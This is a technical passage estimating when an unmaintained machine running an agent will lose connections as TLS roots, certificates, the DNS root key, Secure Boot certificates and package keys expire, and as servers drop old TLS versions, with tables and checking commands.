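DigiCert is preparing to move away from G2 as well. From 15 September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two active TLS roots from each authority, and DigiCert has chosen its G5 roots. It plans to issue from the G5 roots by default from 12 November 2026, although customers whose critical systems depend on the older roots can ask to keep using those for a while.

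In these three cases, the move began between ten months and three years before the browsers' deadline, which gives a rough estimate of when servers will start leaving a root. Servers then move one at a time, as operators renew their certificates.

### When an older trust store works and a newer one fails

Updating a trust store can also break a connection. Around 14 February 2026, Python programs started failing to connect to example.com, a site that developers often use for testing, although browsers could still open it. The blog post *Why can’t Python connect to example.com?* describes a test in which the site loaded with the 31 January 2025 version of certifi but not with the 26 April 2025 version.

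The later certifi version no longer included a root called AAA Certificate Services. According to a bug report quoted in the post, example.com had just moved to a chain that led to this root. The report dates the root's removal from trust stores to early February 2026, but the two certifi versions show that certifi had dropped it by April 2025. The February change was evidently in the server's chain. A program with the newer certifi could therefore have worked for months, then failed without any change on its own machine.

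Browsers got around the problem by downloading a missing intermediate from an address in the certificate, which gave them another path to a root they trusted. Python's standard TLS software doesn't do this. One of certifi's maintainers said that a server that wasn't sending the necessary intermediates was misconfigured, and that certifi would not work around it.

Verification succeeded with the old store because it still contained the root at the end of the chain the server sent. The new store had no matching root, and Python couldn't find another path to a trusted root. HetrixTools had run into the same problem in 2021, when Ubuntu removed a root before it expired.

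According to Sectigo's *Resource Library*, Apple will release an update in the week of 2 November 2026 that removes the AAA Certificate Services root from parts of macOS. If a server still depends on that root and sends no other usable certificate path, some updated Macs could fail to connect to it, while Macs without the update would still connect.

This is an unusual advantage for the frozen client, and the server's operator can end it at any time by changing the chain. But automatic updates don't always extend the life of an unattended program, because an update that removes a root can stop the program from connecting to a server it needs.

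### Results for two authorities and three freeze dates

The table applies the method to two large certificate authorities, with estimates for trust stores frozen in 2015, 2020 and December 2026. The expiry dates come from the certificates and the authorities' documents. The years in which clients will fail are inferences, which assume that the client and server still share a TLS version and that the machine's clock is right.

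| Store frozen in | Google Trust Services, through GTS Root R1 | Let's Encrypt, through ISRG Root X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Until 28 January 2028 at the latest on the present chain | Already failed, in 2021 for most clients and by 2024 for old Android phones |
| 2020 | Probably until about 2031, and 22 June 2036 at the latest | Probably until some time between 2030 and September 2032, and June 2035 at the latest |
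| December 2026 | The same as for 2020 | The same as for 2020, but with access to a few more sites |

#### Google Trust Services

Google Trust Services is the authority that issues certificates for Google's own services and for other sites. Google's application to Mozilla gives the validity of its main root, GTS Root R1, as 22 June 2016 to 22 June 2036. Older clients need a cross-signature from GlobalSign Root CA, GlobalSign's oldest root. Google Trust Services' *March 2025 - Alternate Chains Update* (2025) describes both paths, here with an intermediate called WR1:

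- **With the cross-signature:** site certificate ← WR1 ← GTS Root R1 ← GlobalSign Root CA
- **Without it:** site certificate ← WR1 ← GTS Root R1

A store frozen in 2015 can't contain GTS Root R1, which didn't exist yet, so the client needs the first path. Hurst (2021), writing for Google Trust Services, said the cross-signature would expire on 28 January 2028, and GlobalSign gives the same date for its own root. Ignoring a root's expiry date, which helped old Android phones in 2021, won't help clients here because the cross-signature expires too.

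The 2015 client could fail sooner. Hurst wrote that Google would stop supplying the cross-signature once old devices no longer needed it. Sites can also already choose the path without it, which this client can't use.

A later date is also possible, as in 2020, when IdenTrust's extension surprised forecasters. Google said in 2017 that it had secured an option for a cross-signature from GlobalSign's Root R3, which expires in March 2029. If Google could still use that option, a 2015 client with R3 in its store might keep working for about fourteen more months. Google also owns a GlobalSign root, R4, which expires on 19 January 2038, but it would help only if the old store already had it and the server sent a chain leading to it.

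A store frozen in 2020 should contain GTS Root R1. Google Trust Services warns that devices from before 2018 may lack it, but says nearly all modern ones have it. A client with that root can use the shorter path, so the 2028 expiry should not affect it.

Software that uses OpenSSL 1.0.2 may be an exception. If a server keeps sending the cross-signature after it expires, the library may reject the connection, as it did in 2021. This time, operators would have no reason to keep sending it, because the expired cross-signature wouldn't help old phones. Any failures would probably come from servers that operators forgot to update, and the clients would recover once the operators corrected the chain.

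The next date after 2028 is June 2031, when GTS Root R1's key reaches Mozilla's 15-year limit. Google will need to move its servers to a newer root by then. Judging by DigiCert's and GlobalSign's timing, it might start between 2028 and 2030. The 2020 client would keep working if Google cross-signed the new root with GTS Root R1 and its servers sent the cross-signed certificate, but only until GTS Root R1 expires on 22 June 2036.

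Chrome's limit of two roots per authority adds some uncertainty before that. In April 2026, Google Trust Services still had four roots that Mozilla accepted for websites. If GTS Root R1 is not one of the two Google keeps in Chrome, servers could start switching away from it by September 2027.

A store frozen in December 2026 has the same limits because it depends on the same root. The six extra years of updates would extend the estimate only if they had added a newer Google root that servers later used.

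Google tells developers not to treat any of its certificate chains as permanent and to update their list of roots at least twice a year. It also expects to support Merkle Tree Certificates, a new kind of certificate, and says the certificate type may change at any time. A frozen client that can't read the new kind would keep working only while Google still offered the old one.

#### Let's Encrypt

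The limits for ISRG Root X1 are less obvious because it has more than one end date. Let's Encrypt created the root on 4 June 2015 and lists it as "trusted until" 4 June 2030, when its key will be 15 years old. According to Let's Encrypt's *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*, the certificate itself is valid for 20 years, which takes it to June 2035.

Software makers had not yet accepted ISRG Root X1 in 2015, so a trust store frozen that year lacks it. Such a store can also no longer verify Let's Encrypt certificates through IdenTrust's root.

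A store frozen in 2020 normally has X1. For a site with an RSA certificate, the older of the two types that Let's Encrypt issues, the default chain is now:

site certificate ← YR1 ← Root YR ← ISRG Root X1

YR1 expires on 2 September 2028, but Let's Encrypt can replace it without any change to the client. The cross-signature from X1 to Root YR expires on 2 September 2032, according to a copy in the forum thread *Today (re)issued Certificates from Issuer YR2 have a Revoked Cert in Chain*. Unless Let's Encrypt issues another cross-signature, a client with X1 but not Root YR can't use the chain after that date.

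Gable (2025), in *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, explained that the chain has to include both roots so that it works for clients that don't have Root YR yet and for those that will remove X1 soon after they receive Root YR. Gable also said the new cross-signatures would last seven years, so that they would not be close to expiry when Let's Encrypt created its next set of roots, presumably in 2030.

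Let's Encrypt will probably need X1 until around 2030, because Root YR was not in any major trust store in 2026 and Mozilla says inclusion takes two or three years. After that, it might drop the cross-signature at any point before September 2032, as it dropped IdenTrust's early in 2024. It could instead use X1 to issue a new cross-signature, but clients that check a root's dates would still reject X1 once it expires in June 2035.

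A store frozen in December 2026 has the same limits for sites that use this chain. It should also contain ISRG Root X2, which Let's Encrypt created in September 2020. Some sites with the newer ECDSA type of certificate send a shorter chain that ends at X2. Let's Encrypt says this chain works only for clients whose stores were updated after about 2022, so the December 2026 client can reach those sites and the 2020 client can't.

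X2 may not help for longer, though, because under Gable's plan its cross-signature on Root YE also lasts seven years. Without a renewal, that path would end around 2032 too. To avoid relying on either cross-signature, a client needs Root YR and Root YE in its own store. If Let's Encrypt submits them at the end of 2026 and inclusion takes as long as Mozilla says, a store would have to be frozen in about 2029 or later to include them.

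## Checking the machine's other dated keys: server certificates, the DNS root key, boot and package signatures

A trust store determines which servers a machine can call, but the machine usually depends on other dated keys too. If it runs a public service, it presents its own certificate. Its firmware, package manager and browser check signatures on software, and the DNS resolver it uses may rely on a root key that changes every few years.

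A list of these keys should record how programs check each expiry date as well as the date itself, because a date has no effect unless a program checks it. Some programs compare the date with the current time and refuse to continue once it has passed. In 2021, Firefox enforced the expiry date on Let's Encrypt's old root certificate, but Android did not. Other programs compare the date with the time of signing, so they still accept an old signature after the key expires.

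A program that checks a key only at startup can keep running past the expiry date, then fail at the next restart. `openssl x509 -in FILE -noout -enddate` prints a certificate's expiry date, and `gpg --show-keys FILE` shows the expiry date of the kind of key that many package managers use.

### Certificates the machine presents

An agent that takes requests at a public web address needs a server certificate, which is usually the first of its keys to expire. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates from 398 days to 47. The limit depends on the date of issue, as Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out:

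| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The last 398-day certificates will therefore expire in mid-April 2027. These limits apply only to certificate authorities that browsers trust, so a certificate an operator made for a private network can last for decades.

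Most popular sites already use certificates with shorter lifetimes than the current limit allows. On 13 June 2026, Helme scanned a list of the million most popular sites and examined 658,294 certificates. He found that 77.4% had a lifetime of 48 to 90 days, 7.6% had 91 to 200 days, and 14.7% had 201 to 398 days. Only 0.3% lasted 47 days or less. A forgotten server may differ from a popular site, but if it uses a free certificate from Let's Encrypt, that certificate probably lasts 90 days.

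Such short lifetimes are practical because a program on the server can renew the certificate without anyone's help:

1. The program notices that the certificate is close to expiry and asks the authority for a new one.
2. The authority sends a value for the program to publish on the website or in the domain's address records.
3. The authority looks for the value there, which proves that the program controls the domain.
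4. The program downloads the new certificate and tells the web server to load it.

Renewal can continue for years after the operator leaves, but several things can break it. The renewal program is itself a TLS client, so it must support a TLS version that the authority's server accepts and trust the root behind that server's certificate. The authority can withdraw the version of the renewal protocol that the program uses, as Let's Encrypt did with its first version in 2021. If nobody pays for the domain name, the program can no longer prove control of it. A web server that never reloads its certificate files will keep presenting the old certificate after a successful renewal.

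The shorter lifetimes can cause failures too. A program set to renew every 60 days works with 90-day certificates, but with 47-day certificates it would leave the site without a valid one for 13 days in every 60. Other operators prove control of a domain by hand and rely on the certificate authority to reuse that proof for later certificates. The CA/Browser Forum is reducing the time an authority may reuse it from 398 days to 10. Hicks (2026) points out in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that operators will then have to prove control again for nearly every certificate.

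When renewal breaks, the site has until its last certificate expires. If the program renews 90-day certificates when 30 days remain, that leaves between 30 and 90 days, depending on when the last renewal took place. If it renews 47-day certificates after the same fraction of their life, two-thirds, the range is about 16 to 47 days.

An expired server certificate affects those who call the agent. The agent's own calls still work because they rely on the other server's certificate. An agent that acts only on incoming requests may have nothing to do, although its loop would still work if a request arrived.

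The one exception is that some services, especially inside companies, also require the client to present a certificate. If the agent's client certificate expires, such a service can reject its calls, and an agent that reaches its hosted model through such a service would stop.

### The DNS root key

To connect to a server by name, a machine first gets the server's numerical address from a resolver, a program that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS). The resolver may run on the same machine, on the office router or at an internet provider. Some resolvers use a system called DNSSEC to detect forged answers by checking their digital signatures. Those signatures trace back to one root key, and the resolver stores its own copy of that key's public half.

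ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, manages this key through its IANA department. The resolver's copy has no written expiry date. It becomes useless when IANA withdraws the old key and starts signing with a new one, on a published date. IANA has done this twice, on 11 October 2018 and 11 October 2026.

#### Which resolvers pick up the new key

Many resolvers can replace the DNS root key without a software update. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes the method, in which the old key signs a list that includes the new one. A resolver that supports automatic updates starts to trust the new key after seeing it in that list for at least 30 days.

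For the 2026 change, IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives these dates:

- **11 January 2025:** the new key, KSK-2024, appeared in the root of the DNS.
- **10 February 2025:** resolvers with automatic updates could begin to trust it.
- **11 October 2026:** KSK-2024 replaced the old key, KSK-2017, for signing.
- **11 January 2027:** IANA plans to revoke KSK-2017.
- **22 March 2027:** IANA plans to remove KSK-2017 from the root.

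An unmaintained resolver thus had 21 months to pick up the new key, but it had to be running and online for a month of that time and to save the key. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warns that a resolver can lose its saved keys during a migration or update. A container that always restarts from an old image could lose them too.

Other resolvers need someone to supply the new key. The maintainer of dnsmasq, a small resolver found in many routers, expects it to arrive with software updates. A resolver that still has only the old key after the switch usually can't recover by itself, because the new key is no longer signed with the old one. To check a resolver, its owner can look in its list of trusted root keys for 38696, the number of the new key, KSK-2024. The old key, KSK-2017, has the number 20326.

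Nobody knew beforehand how many resolvers would fail. In July 2026, ICANN reported that over 95% of the resolvers that tell the root servers which keys they trust had the new key. But APNIC points out that such figures leave out resolvers that don't report, and count a resolver with one user the same as one with millions.

APNIC tried to measure users instead, by having their browsers look up special names that a resolver answers differently depending on its keys. In April 2026 this test suggested that under 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers had the new key, a result APNIC called improbable. The test relies on a resolver returning an error, but an error prompts the user's machine to try another resolver, which can hide the first one's answer. After APNIC added another check, 12% of the samples indicated trust in the new key, 7% indicated no trust, and the rest were unclear.

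#### What happened in 2018 and 2026

ICANN had planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year because of confusing signals from resolvers. ICANN expected some operators to be unprepared but found that they were well prepared, according to its report *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). Arends's *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* lists fewer than ten reports of trouble on social media, mailing lists and forums. Two outages, at internet providers in Ireland and Vermont, may also have been connected to the change.

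The second change also happened on schedule, at 14:00 UTC. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the switch was complete. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no known major disruption in the first days of the root key change, but describes two forum reports. One administrator said that signature-checking servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left email stuck. The owner of an ASUS router reported that the router's firmware had only the old key.

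*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) investigated another ASUS router, which had the manufacturer's latest firmware, from 31 August 2026. This router too had only the old key. The day after the switch, it could find Reddit's main site but not its image servers, and two unrelated sites failed completely. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all of them. The test covered one router with signature checking turned on, and Niiranen did not establish whether that is the factory setting. Still, it shows that a recent update doesn't guarantee a recent root key, since the key's freeze date was at least two years older than the firmware's.

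The failure was partial because resolvers store earlier answers. Domain Brief notes that they may keep the old list of root keys for up to two days, so some failures appear late. Unsigned domains can fail too, because a strict resolver needs the root key to confirm that they are unsigned.

#### What a missing root key does to an agent

If an agent uses a hosted model and its only resolver lacks the new root key, the agent stops once the stored DNS answers expire, because it can't look up the model company's address. A self-hosted agent in the same position can still call a model on its own machine, but it loses the remote tools it reaches by name. A machine with a second, working resolver will probably use that one instead. If the machine relies on Google's or Cloudflare's resolver, their staff are responsible for updating the key. A machine whose resolver doesn't check signatures isn't affected.

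The next change could come around 2029. IANA aims for one every three years, although the last two were eight years apart. The next change will also switch the signing method from RSA to ECDSA, and ICANN's *Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) confirms that the plan will go ahead. Automatic key updates won't be enough for a resolver whose software can't check ECDSA signatures.

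### Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot is a check that a computer's firmware makes before the operating system starts. The firmware holds a list of trusted certificates and runs only startup software whose signature matches one of them. Most PCs rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Digital Citizen's *Windows Secure Boot certificate updates are still rolling out* lists their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

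According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the replacement certificates will still start and operate normally after the old ones expire, and standard Windows updates will continue to install. The machine will no longer receive new protections for the startup process, which Microsoft calls a "degraded security state" in *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026).

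The firmware therefore continues to accept startup software it already accepts, even after the certificates expire. Expiry restricts what Microsoft can newly sign with the old certificates. For example, Microsoft will no longer be able to use the expired certificate to add to the list of blocked startup programs, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*.

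Most supported Windows machines receive the replacement Secure Boot certificates automatically. Machines running unsupported systems, including Windows 10 without a paid support extension, will not, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*. An abandoned PC could easily be one of these, but it should still restart with its existing startup software.

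Changing that software is riskier. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* warns of possible later effects on third-party startup programs, which many Linux systems use. If an automatic update installed such a program signed only under a 2023 certificate, a machine whose firmware lacked that certificate would run normally until its next restart, when the firmware would reject the program. On Linux, `mokutil --db` lists the certificates the firmware accepts.

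### Keys that sign software packages

Linux machines usually download updates from a repository, a server that holds software packages and a signed index of them. Each machine keeps the repository's public key, which often has an expiry date. On Debian and Ubuntu, the package tool APT checks the signature each time it downloads the index. If the key has expired, APT reports an error and keeps the previous index.

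The installed programs continue to run, even after a restart, because APT doesn't check them again when they start. An expired repository key mainly brings the freeze date forward by stopping automatic updates from that repository.

Distributions normally send out a new key as an ordinary update while the old one still works. A machine that stays online during that period should receive it, but one that is switched off may come back with only the expired key. A repository run by a small company may have no such procedure and ask its users to install the new key themselves. If nobody does, the software from that repository can be years out of date while the rest of the machine is current.

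An agent would encounter the expired key only if it tried to install something from that repository. It could become unable to add new tools while keeping all its existing ones.

### When Firefox enforced an expired signing certificate

An expired signing certificate can also disable software that is already installed. Firefox accepts add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if they have a valid signature from Mozilla. The intermediate certificate behind those signatures expired at midnight UTC on 4 May 2019, according to Mooney, in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*. Almost all add-ons then stopped working for millions of users.

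The add-ons had not changed, and they could fail without a browser restart. Firefox rechecked installed add-ons about once a day, so people lost theirs at different times. Unlike APT, which checks a signature when it downloads something, Firefox kept applying the expiry date to software already in use.

Mozilla knew in advance when the certificate would expire. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that Mozilla had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it, but staff believed that Firefox ignored the expiry dates. Mozilla later traced part of this mistake to an earlier incident, in which developers had turned off the expiry check for the certificate at the end of the chain, while the check on the intermediate certificate stayed active. Mozilla's test plan didn't include running the browser with a future date, so nobody discovered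 the mistake beforehand.

If a program's own developers can be wrong about whether it enforces a date, its documentation may be wrong too. A test with the clock set past the date is better evidence.

Maintained copies of Firefox got the repair through new versions. For versions 47 to 60, Mozilla offered a fix that users had to install themselves, so an unattended copy would have stayed broken. An agent that controlled such a browser through an add-on would have lost that tool. The agent would have stopped completely only if it needed the browser to reach its model or had no other way to act.

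### Dates and effects compared

The table assumes nobody installs a replacement key by hand. "Running" means the machine stays on past the date, and "restarted" means it is started again after it.

| Key | Date | What enforces it | Running machine | Restarted machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server certificate the machine presents | At most 200 days after issue now, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029 | The software of whoever calls the machine | Callers get an error; outgoing calls still work | The same, unless a renewed certificate was waiting for the web server to load it |
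| DNS root key KSK-2017 | 11 October 2026 | Resolvers that check signatures | If the resolver lacks the new key, lookups fail as stored answers run out | Lookups can fail at once if the restart clears the stored answers |
| Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates | 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026 | Not enforced against existing startup software | No effect on programs; no new startup protections | Starts normally, unless an update has installed startup software that needs a 2023 certificate |
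| Package-repository key | Written in the key, if it has an expiry date | The package tool, such as APT | Updates from that repository stop; installed programs continue | The same |
| Firefox add-on signing certificate | 4 May 2019 | Firefox | Add-ons stop at the next daily check | Add-ons remain disabled |

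## Working out when servers will refuse an old protocol version

A client with the right roots in its trust store still can't connect unless it shares a version of TLS with the server. The relevant versions are TLS 1.0 (1999), TLS 1.1 (2006), TLS 1.2 (2008) and TLS 1.3 (2018). Few operators say years ahead when they will drop an old version, so past removals are the main evidence for future ones.

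### How the two sides settle on a version

TLS 1.3 introduced the list of versions that a client sends at the start of the handshake. Older clients send only the number of the highest version they support, and the server replies with the highest version it supports up to that number. TLS 1.3 changed the method because some network equipment broke the connection when it received an unfamiliar version number. A TLS 1.3 client therefore still puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old place and adds its real list in a separate field, which older servers ignore.

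Both methods normally lead to the same result. Suppose the client supports every version from *c*min to *c*max, and the server every version from *s*min to *s*max. They can connect if

max(*c*min, *s*min) ≤ min(*c*max, *s*max)

and they use min(*c*max, *s*max), the newest version they share. On a frozen client *c*max never changes. It does no harm when the server adds newer versions, and the connection fails only when the operator raises *s*min above *c*max. An unmaintained server has the opposite problem, because it loses visitors when their browsers raise *c*min above the newest version it supports.

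When the client and server have no TLS version in common, programs built on OpenSSL usually report the server's "protocol_version" error as "tlsv1 alert protocol version". Some servers send a vaguer "handshake_failure" error or just close the connection, which looks like a network fault. The connection fails before the client sends its HTTP request, so the client gets no status code or error page.

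Equipment between the client and the server can also cause the failure. A reader commenting on *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021), a post for the security training organisation SANS, described a postal meter that stopped working after an update over Christmas. A firewall that inspected encrypted traffic was corrupting the meter's TLS 1.0 handshakes, and the meter worked again once the reader exempted it from inspection.

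### The removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Server operators dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1 over a period of at least eight years. Some large services did so in 2018, partly because the payment card industry required websites that handle cards to stop using TLS 1.0 by 30 June. GitHub, which hosts software projects, switched off both versions in February 2018, and several developer tools broke, according to DigiCert's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 & 1.1* (2018).

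Cloudflare (2018) gave users of its API, the interface through which programs control its services, twelve weeks' notice and this schedule:

1. From 30 April, replies to calls made over TLS 1.0 or 1.1 would include a warning.
2. On 7 May, for 24 hours, every such call would get an HTTP 400 error with an explanation, and Cloudflare would not carry out the request.
3. On 4 June, Cloudflare would disable both versions permanently.

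Under this schedule, an unattended program would have failed for a day in May, recovered, and then failed permanently four weeks later. The first two steps left the TLS connection working so that the program could receive a readable message. An AI agent might have understood it if its tool passed the whole reply to the model, but the agent would still have needed a newer TLS library. The change applied only to Cloudflare's own API and control panel, and customers could decide which versions to allow on their own sites.

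Browser makers followed in October 2018, when Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop both versions in March 2020. Microsoft later postponed its date, but by March 2021 every mainstream browser had removed them, according to Kopriva. This cut off old servers rather than old clients. Operators whose servers offered nothing newer had to upgrade, but they could leave the old versions on as well.

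*RFC 8996* formally banned the old versions the same month. Moriarty and Farrell, who wrote it, argued that those versions lacked support for current cryptographic algorithms, that removing them would leave less code to attack, misconfigure or maintain, and that the years since 2008 had been enough time to move to TLS 1.2.

AWS kept the old versions longer for customers with embedded devices and other clients that are hard to update. By the time it began removing them from its API, over 99% of its customers were using TLS 1.2 or later. It told the rest to update by 28 June 2023, then changed its servers one endpoint (a service's address) at a time and finished on 27 February 2024. An old client could have lost access to one AWS service in July 2023 and another in January 2024.

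AWS warned customers by email and through their account pages, which doesn't help if nobody reads the warnings. It couldn't warn people who connected anonymously, for example to download public files, and it might have missed programs that connected less than once a month.

Microsoft postponed the removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 from its cloud service, Azure, more than once. On 24 October 2024, it extended support on several services to 31 August 2025 in *Update on retirement of TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 versions* (2024). The previous deadline was 31 October 2024, a week after the announcement, according to Sanfilippo (2024) in *Azure Will Require TLS 1.2 in Aug. 2025*. For Azure's databases, the original date was August 2024, according to talawren (2025) in *Preparing for the Deprecation of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Azure Databases*.

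Azure Blob Storage took longer still to drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Petri's *Microsoft Moves to Retire TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Azure Blob Storage* gives the successive dates as 1 November 2024, 1 November 2025 and 3 February 2026. Windows Report's *Microsoft Enforces TLS 1.2 Across Azure Blob Storage, Drops Legacy Security Protocols* confirms that Microsoft kept to the last date. Shortly before then, a reader commented on a Microsoft employee's guide to the change (LuisFilipe, 2024, in *Azure Storage*) that their company "has made no effort to address this yet". The guide still gave the superseded November date in two places.

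| Date | Event | Time since TLS 1.2 came out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | GitHub drops TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 9.5 years |
| June 2018 | Cloudflare's date for dropping them from its API | 9.8 years |
| March 2021 | The IETF forbids both | 12.6 years |
| February 2024 | AWS finishes removing both from its API | 15.5 years |
| August 2025 | Azure's extended deadline for most remaining services | 17 years |
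| February 2026 | Azure's file storage drops both | 17.5 years |

The date of the IETF's ban would have been a poor predictor of when any of these companies stopped accepting the old versions. GitHub stopped three years before the ban, AWS finished phasing them out three years after it, and Azure's storage service kept accepting them for nearly five years after it. A company's own announcement is better evidence, but Microsoft postponed its date every time it changed it, so an unattended client may get some extra time.

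### What the surveys count

Surveys of old TLS versions seem to contradict each other, with the share of servers with TLS 1.0 given as about half, about a quarter or almost nothing. They cover different years and different servers, and they don't all record the same thing.

SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse* checks about 150,000 popular websites and records which protocol versions each one accepts. In March 2018, 88% accepted TLS 1.0 and 85% accepted TLS 1.1, according to DigiCert. By 2 May 2024, these shares had fallen to 27.9% and 30%, according to Reflectiz's *TLS 1.0 Inches Closer to Full Retirement (Nearly a Decade Later)*. In the newest figures, from 2025, 23.5% of the sites accepted TLS 1.0, 25.2% accepted TLS 1.1, 100% accepted TLS 1.2 and 75.3% accepted TLS 1.3. SSLInsights dates the TLS 1.3 figure to June.

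Support for TLS 1.0 fell by almost ten percentage points a year between 2018 and 2024, but by only about four in the following year. The operators who still have it switched on may be in no hurry to remove it, or may not know it is on. DigiCert suggested in 2018 that most servers had old versions left on "just in case" or because someone forgot them.

Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, covers far more than popular websites. In March 2021, Kopriva found TLS 1.0 on 50.15% of the web servers in its data and TLS 1.1 on 50.08%, almost the same as six months earlier. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reports around 22% for both. The 2024 count included every public internet address that answered on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. There were between 124 and 166 million of these addresses, and some served only a router's settings page.

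The fall from 50% to 22% may not be entirely real. Shodan found TLS 1.3 on about 25% of addresses both in March 2021 and at the start of 2024, although the share should have risen between those dates. At the end of 2024 it found TLS 1.2 on only 44% of addresses, although practically every popular site accepted it. Perhaps Shodan had started counting many more addresses whose TLS versions it couldn't determine, which would lower every percentage.

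Helme's crawl of the million most popular sites in June 2026 recorded one version per site, the one the site negotiated with a modern client:

| Version negotiated | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 576,464 | 89.1% |
| TLS 1.2 | 70,395 | 10.9% |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0% |
| TLS 1.0 | 106 | 0.02% |

Helme concludes that TLS 1.1 is "extinct", but the crawl can't show that, because a server that accepts every version from 1.0 to 1.3 uses TLS 1.3 with a modern client and so appears in the first row. The 106 sites in the last row offered nothing newer. To count the servers that still accept TLS 1.0, the crawler would have to connect again and offer only that version. SSL Pulse does count the servers that accept each version, and its 2025 figure suggests that a client limited to TLS 1.0 could still share a version with nearly a quarter of popular sites.

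An average over many sites is useful for an agent that browses the web widely, but it is a poor guide to any one server. AWS and Azure had both set their cut-off dates while about a quarter of popular sites still accepted the old versions. A site's size doesn't predict early removal either. According to TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols*, the security company F5 found in 2021 that the 100 busiest sites routinely kept old versions.

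Some servers keep accepting an old protocol version for years after it is banned. The IETF banned SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS 1.0, in June 2015. More than ten years later, *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (Kopriva, 2025) reported that a little over a million servers still accepted it, down from almost two million in January 2025.

### Finding the client's newest version and testing each server

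The estimate starts with the TLS library the program uses, which for most Linux programs is OpenSSL. Python's standard library normally uses OpenSSL too, so a Python program needs suitable releases of both Python and OpenSSL.

| Feature | First OpenSSL release | First Python release with an explicit setting for it |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | 1.0.1 (March 2012) | 3.4 (March 2014) and 2.7.9 (December 2014) |
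| TLS 1.3 | 1.1.1 (September 2018) | 3.7 (June 2018) |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 3.5 (April 2025) | Depends on OpenSSL |

OpenSSL added TLS 1.2 three and a half years after it was published, but added TLS 1.3 after only about a month. A machine last updated in 2011 could therefore lack TLS 1.2, which was published in 2008, while one last updated at the end of 2018 could already have TLS 1.3, which is still the newest version.

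A library may also support a protocol version that the program doesn't use, so testing the program is safer than relying on the library's version number. Internet Explorer didn't enable TLS 1.2 by default until version 11, according to Cloudflare. AWS found that its most common source of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 connections was programs built on releases of Microsoft's .NET Framework before 4.6.2.

1. **Find the newest version the client can use.** `openssl version` shows the system's release, and `python3 -c "import ssl; print(ssl.OPENSSL_VERSION, ssl.HAS_TLSv1_3)"` shows what Python has. The best check is to make the program itself call a service that reports the version it negotiated, such as tlsversion.com, which How's My SSL? (2026) describes.
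2. **Test that version against every server the program needs.** `openssl s_client -connect HOST:443 -tls1_2` offers only TLS 1.2, and `-tls1_3` offers only TLS 1.3. To test TLS 1.0 or 1.1 from a machine with OpenSSL 3, add `-cipher DEFAULT@SECLEVEL=0`, because that release otherwise refuses to use them, and the refusal can look like the server's.
3. **Look for an announcement.** If an operator has published a removal date, use it, and allow for a postponement.
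4. **Otherwise estimate from past lags.** Take the date on which the version's replacement came out, then add 9.5 years for an early server and 17.5 years for a late one.

The last step is based on one round of removals and a few well-documented companies, so its result is only a rough range. It also assumes that nobody finds a serious flaw. Researchers published the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0 in 2014, and the IETF banned that version the following year. A similar attack on a current version could reduce a decade of notice to months.

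A client and server that support the same protocol version still can't connect unless they also share a set of algorithms to use within it. Microsoft's *Legacy TLS cipher suites will be deprecated in M365 services* (2025) announced that Microsoft 365 would stop accepting certain combinations of algorithms in TLS 1.2 on 20 October 2025. Those combinations lacked forward secrecy, so someone who later stole the server's key could decrypt recorded traffic. A client limited to them would fail to connect even though both sides still supported TLS 1.2. A server can therefore refuse a client years before it drops the client's protocol version. The test in step 2 reveals this only if it runs with the client's own library and settings.

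### A client frozen in 2026

An ordinary client frozen in 2026 supports TLS 1.2 and 1.3. There is no published date when servers will refuse both, and several of the existing dates are for ratings or targets.

| Change | Announced or proposed | Extrapolated from past removals | Frozen clients it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers drop TLS 1.2 | No date | First large services around 2028, slower ones around 2036 | Those without TLS 1.3 |
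| Servers drop TLS 1.3 | No date, and no replacement yet | Hardly before the late 2030s | All |
| Servers require post-quantum key exchange | Google and Cloudflare aim to finish their own migrations in 2029 | No comparable removal to go by | Those with a library that lacks it, such as OpenSSL before 3.5 |
| Servers stop using RSA and elliptic-curve certificates | US proposal to disallow these algorithms after 2035 | No comparable removal to go by | Those that can't check a newer kind of signature |

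#### The end of TLS 1.2 and 1.3

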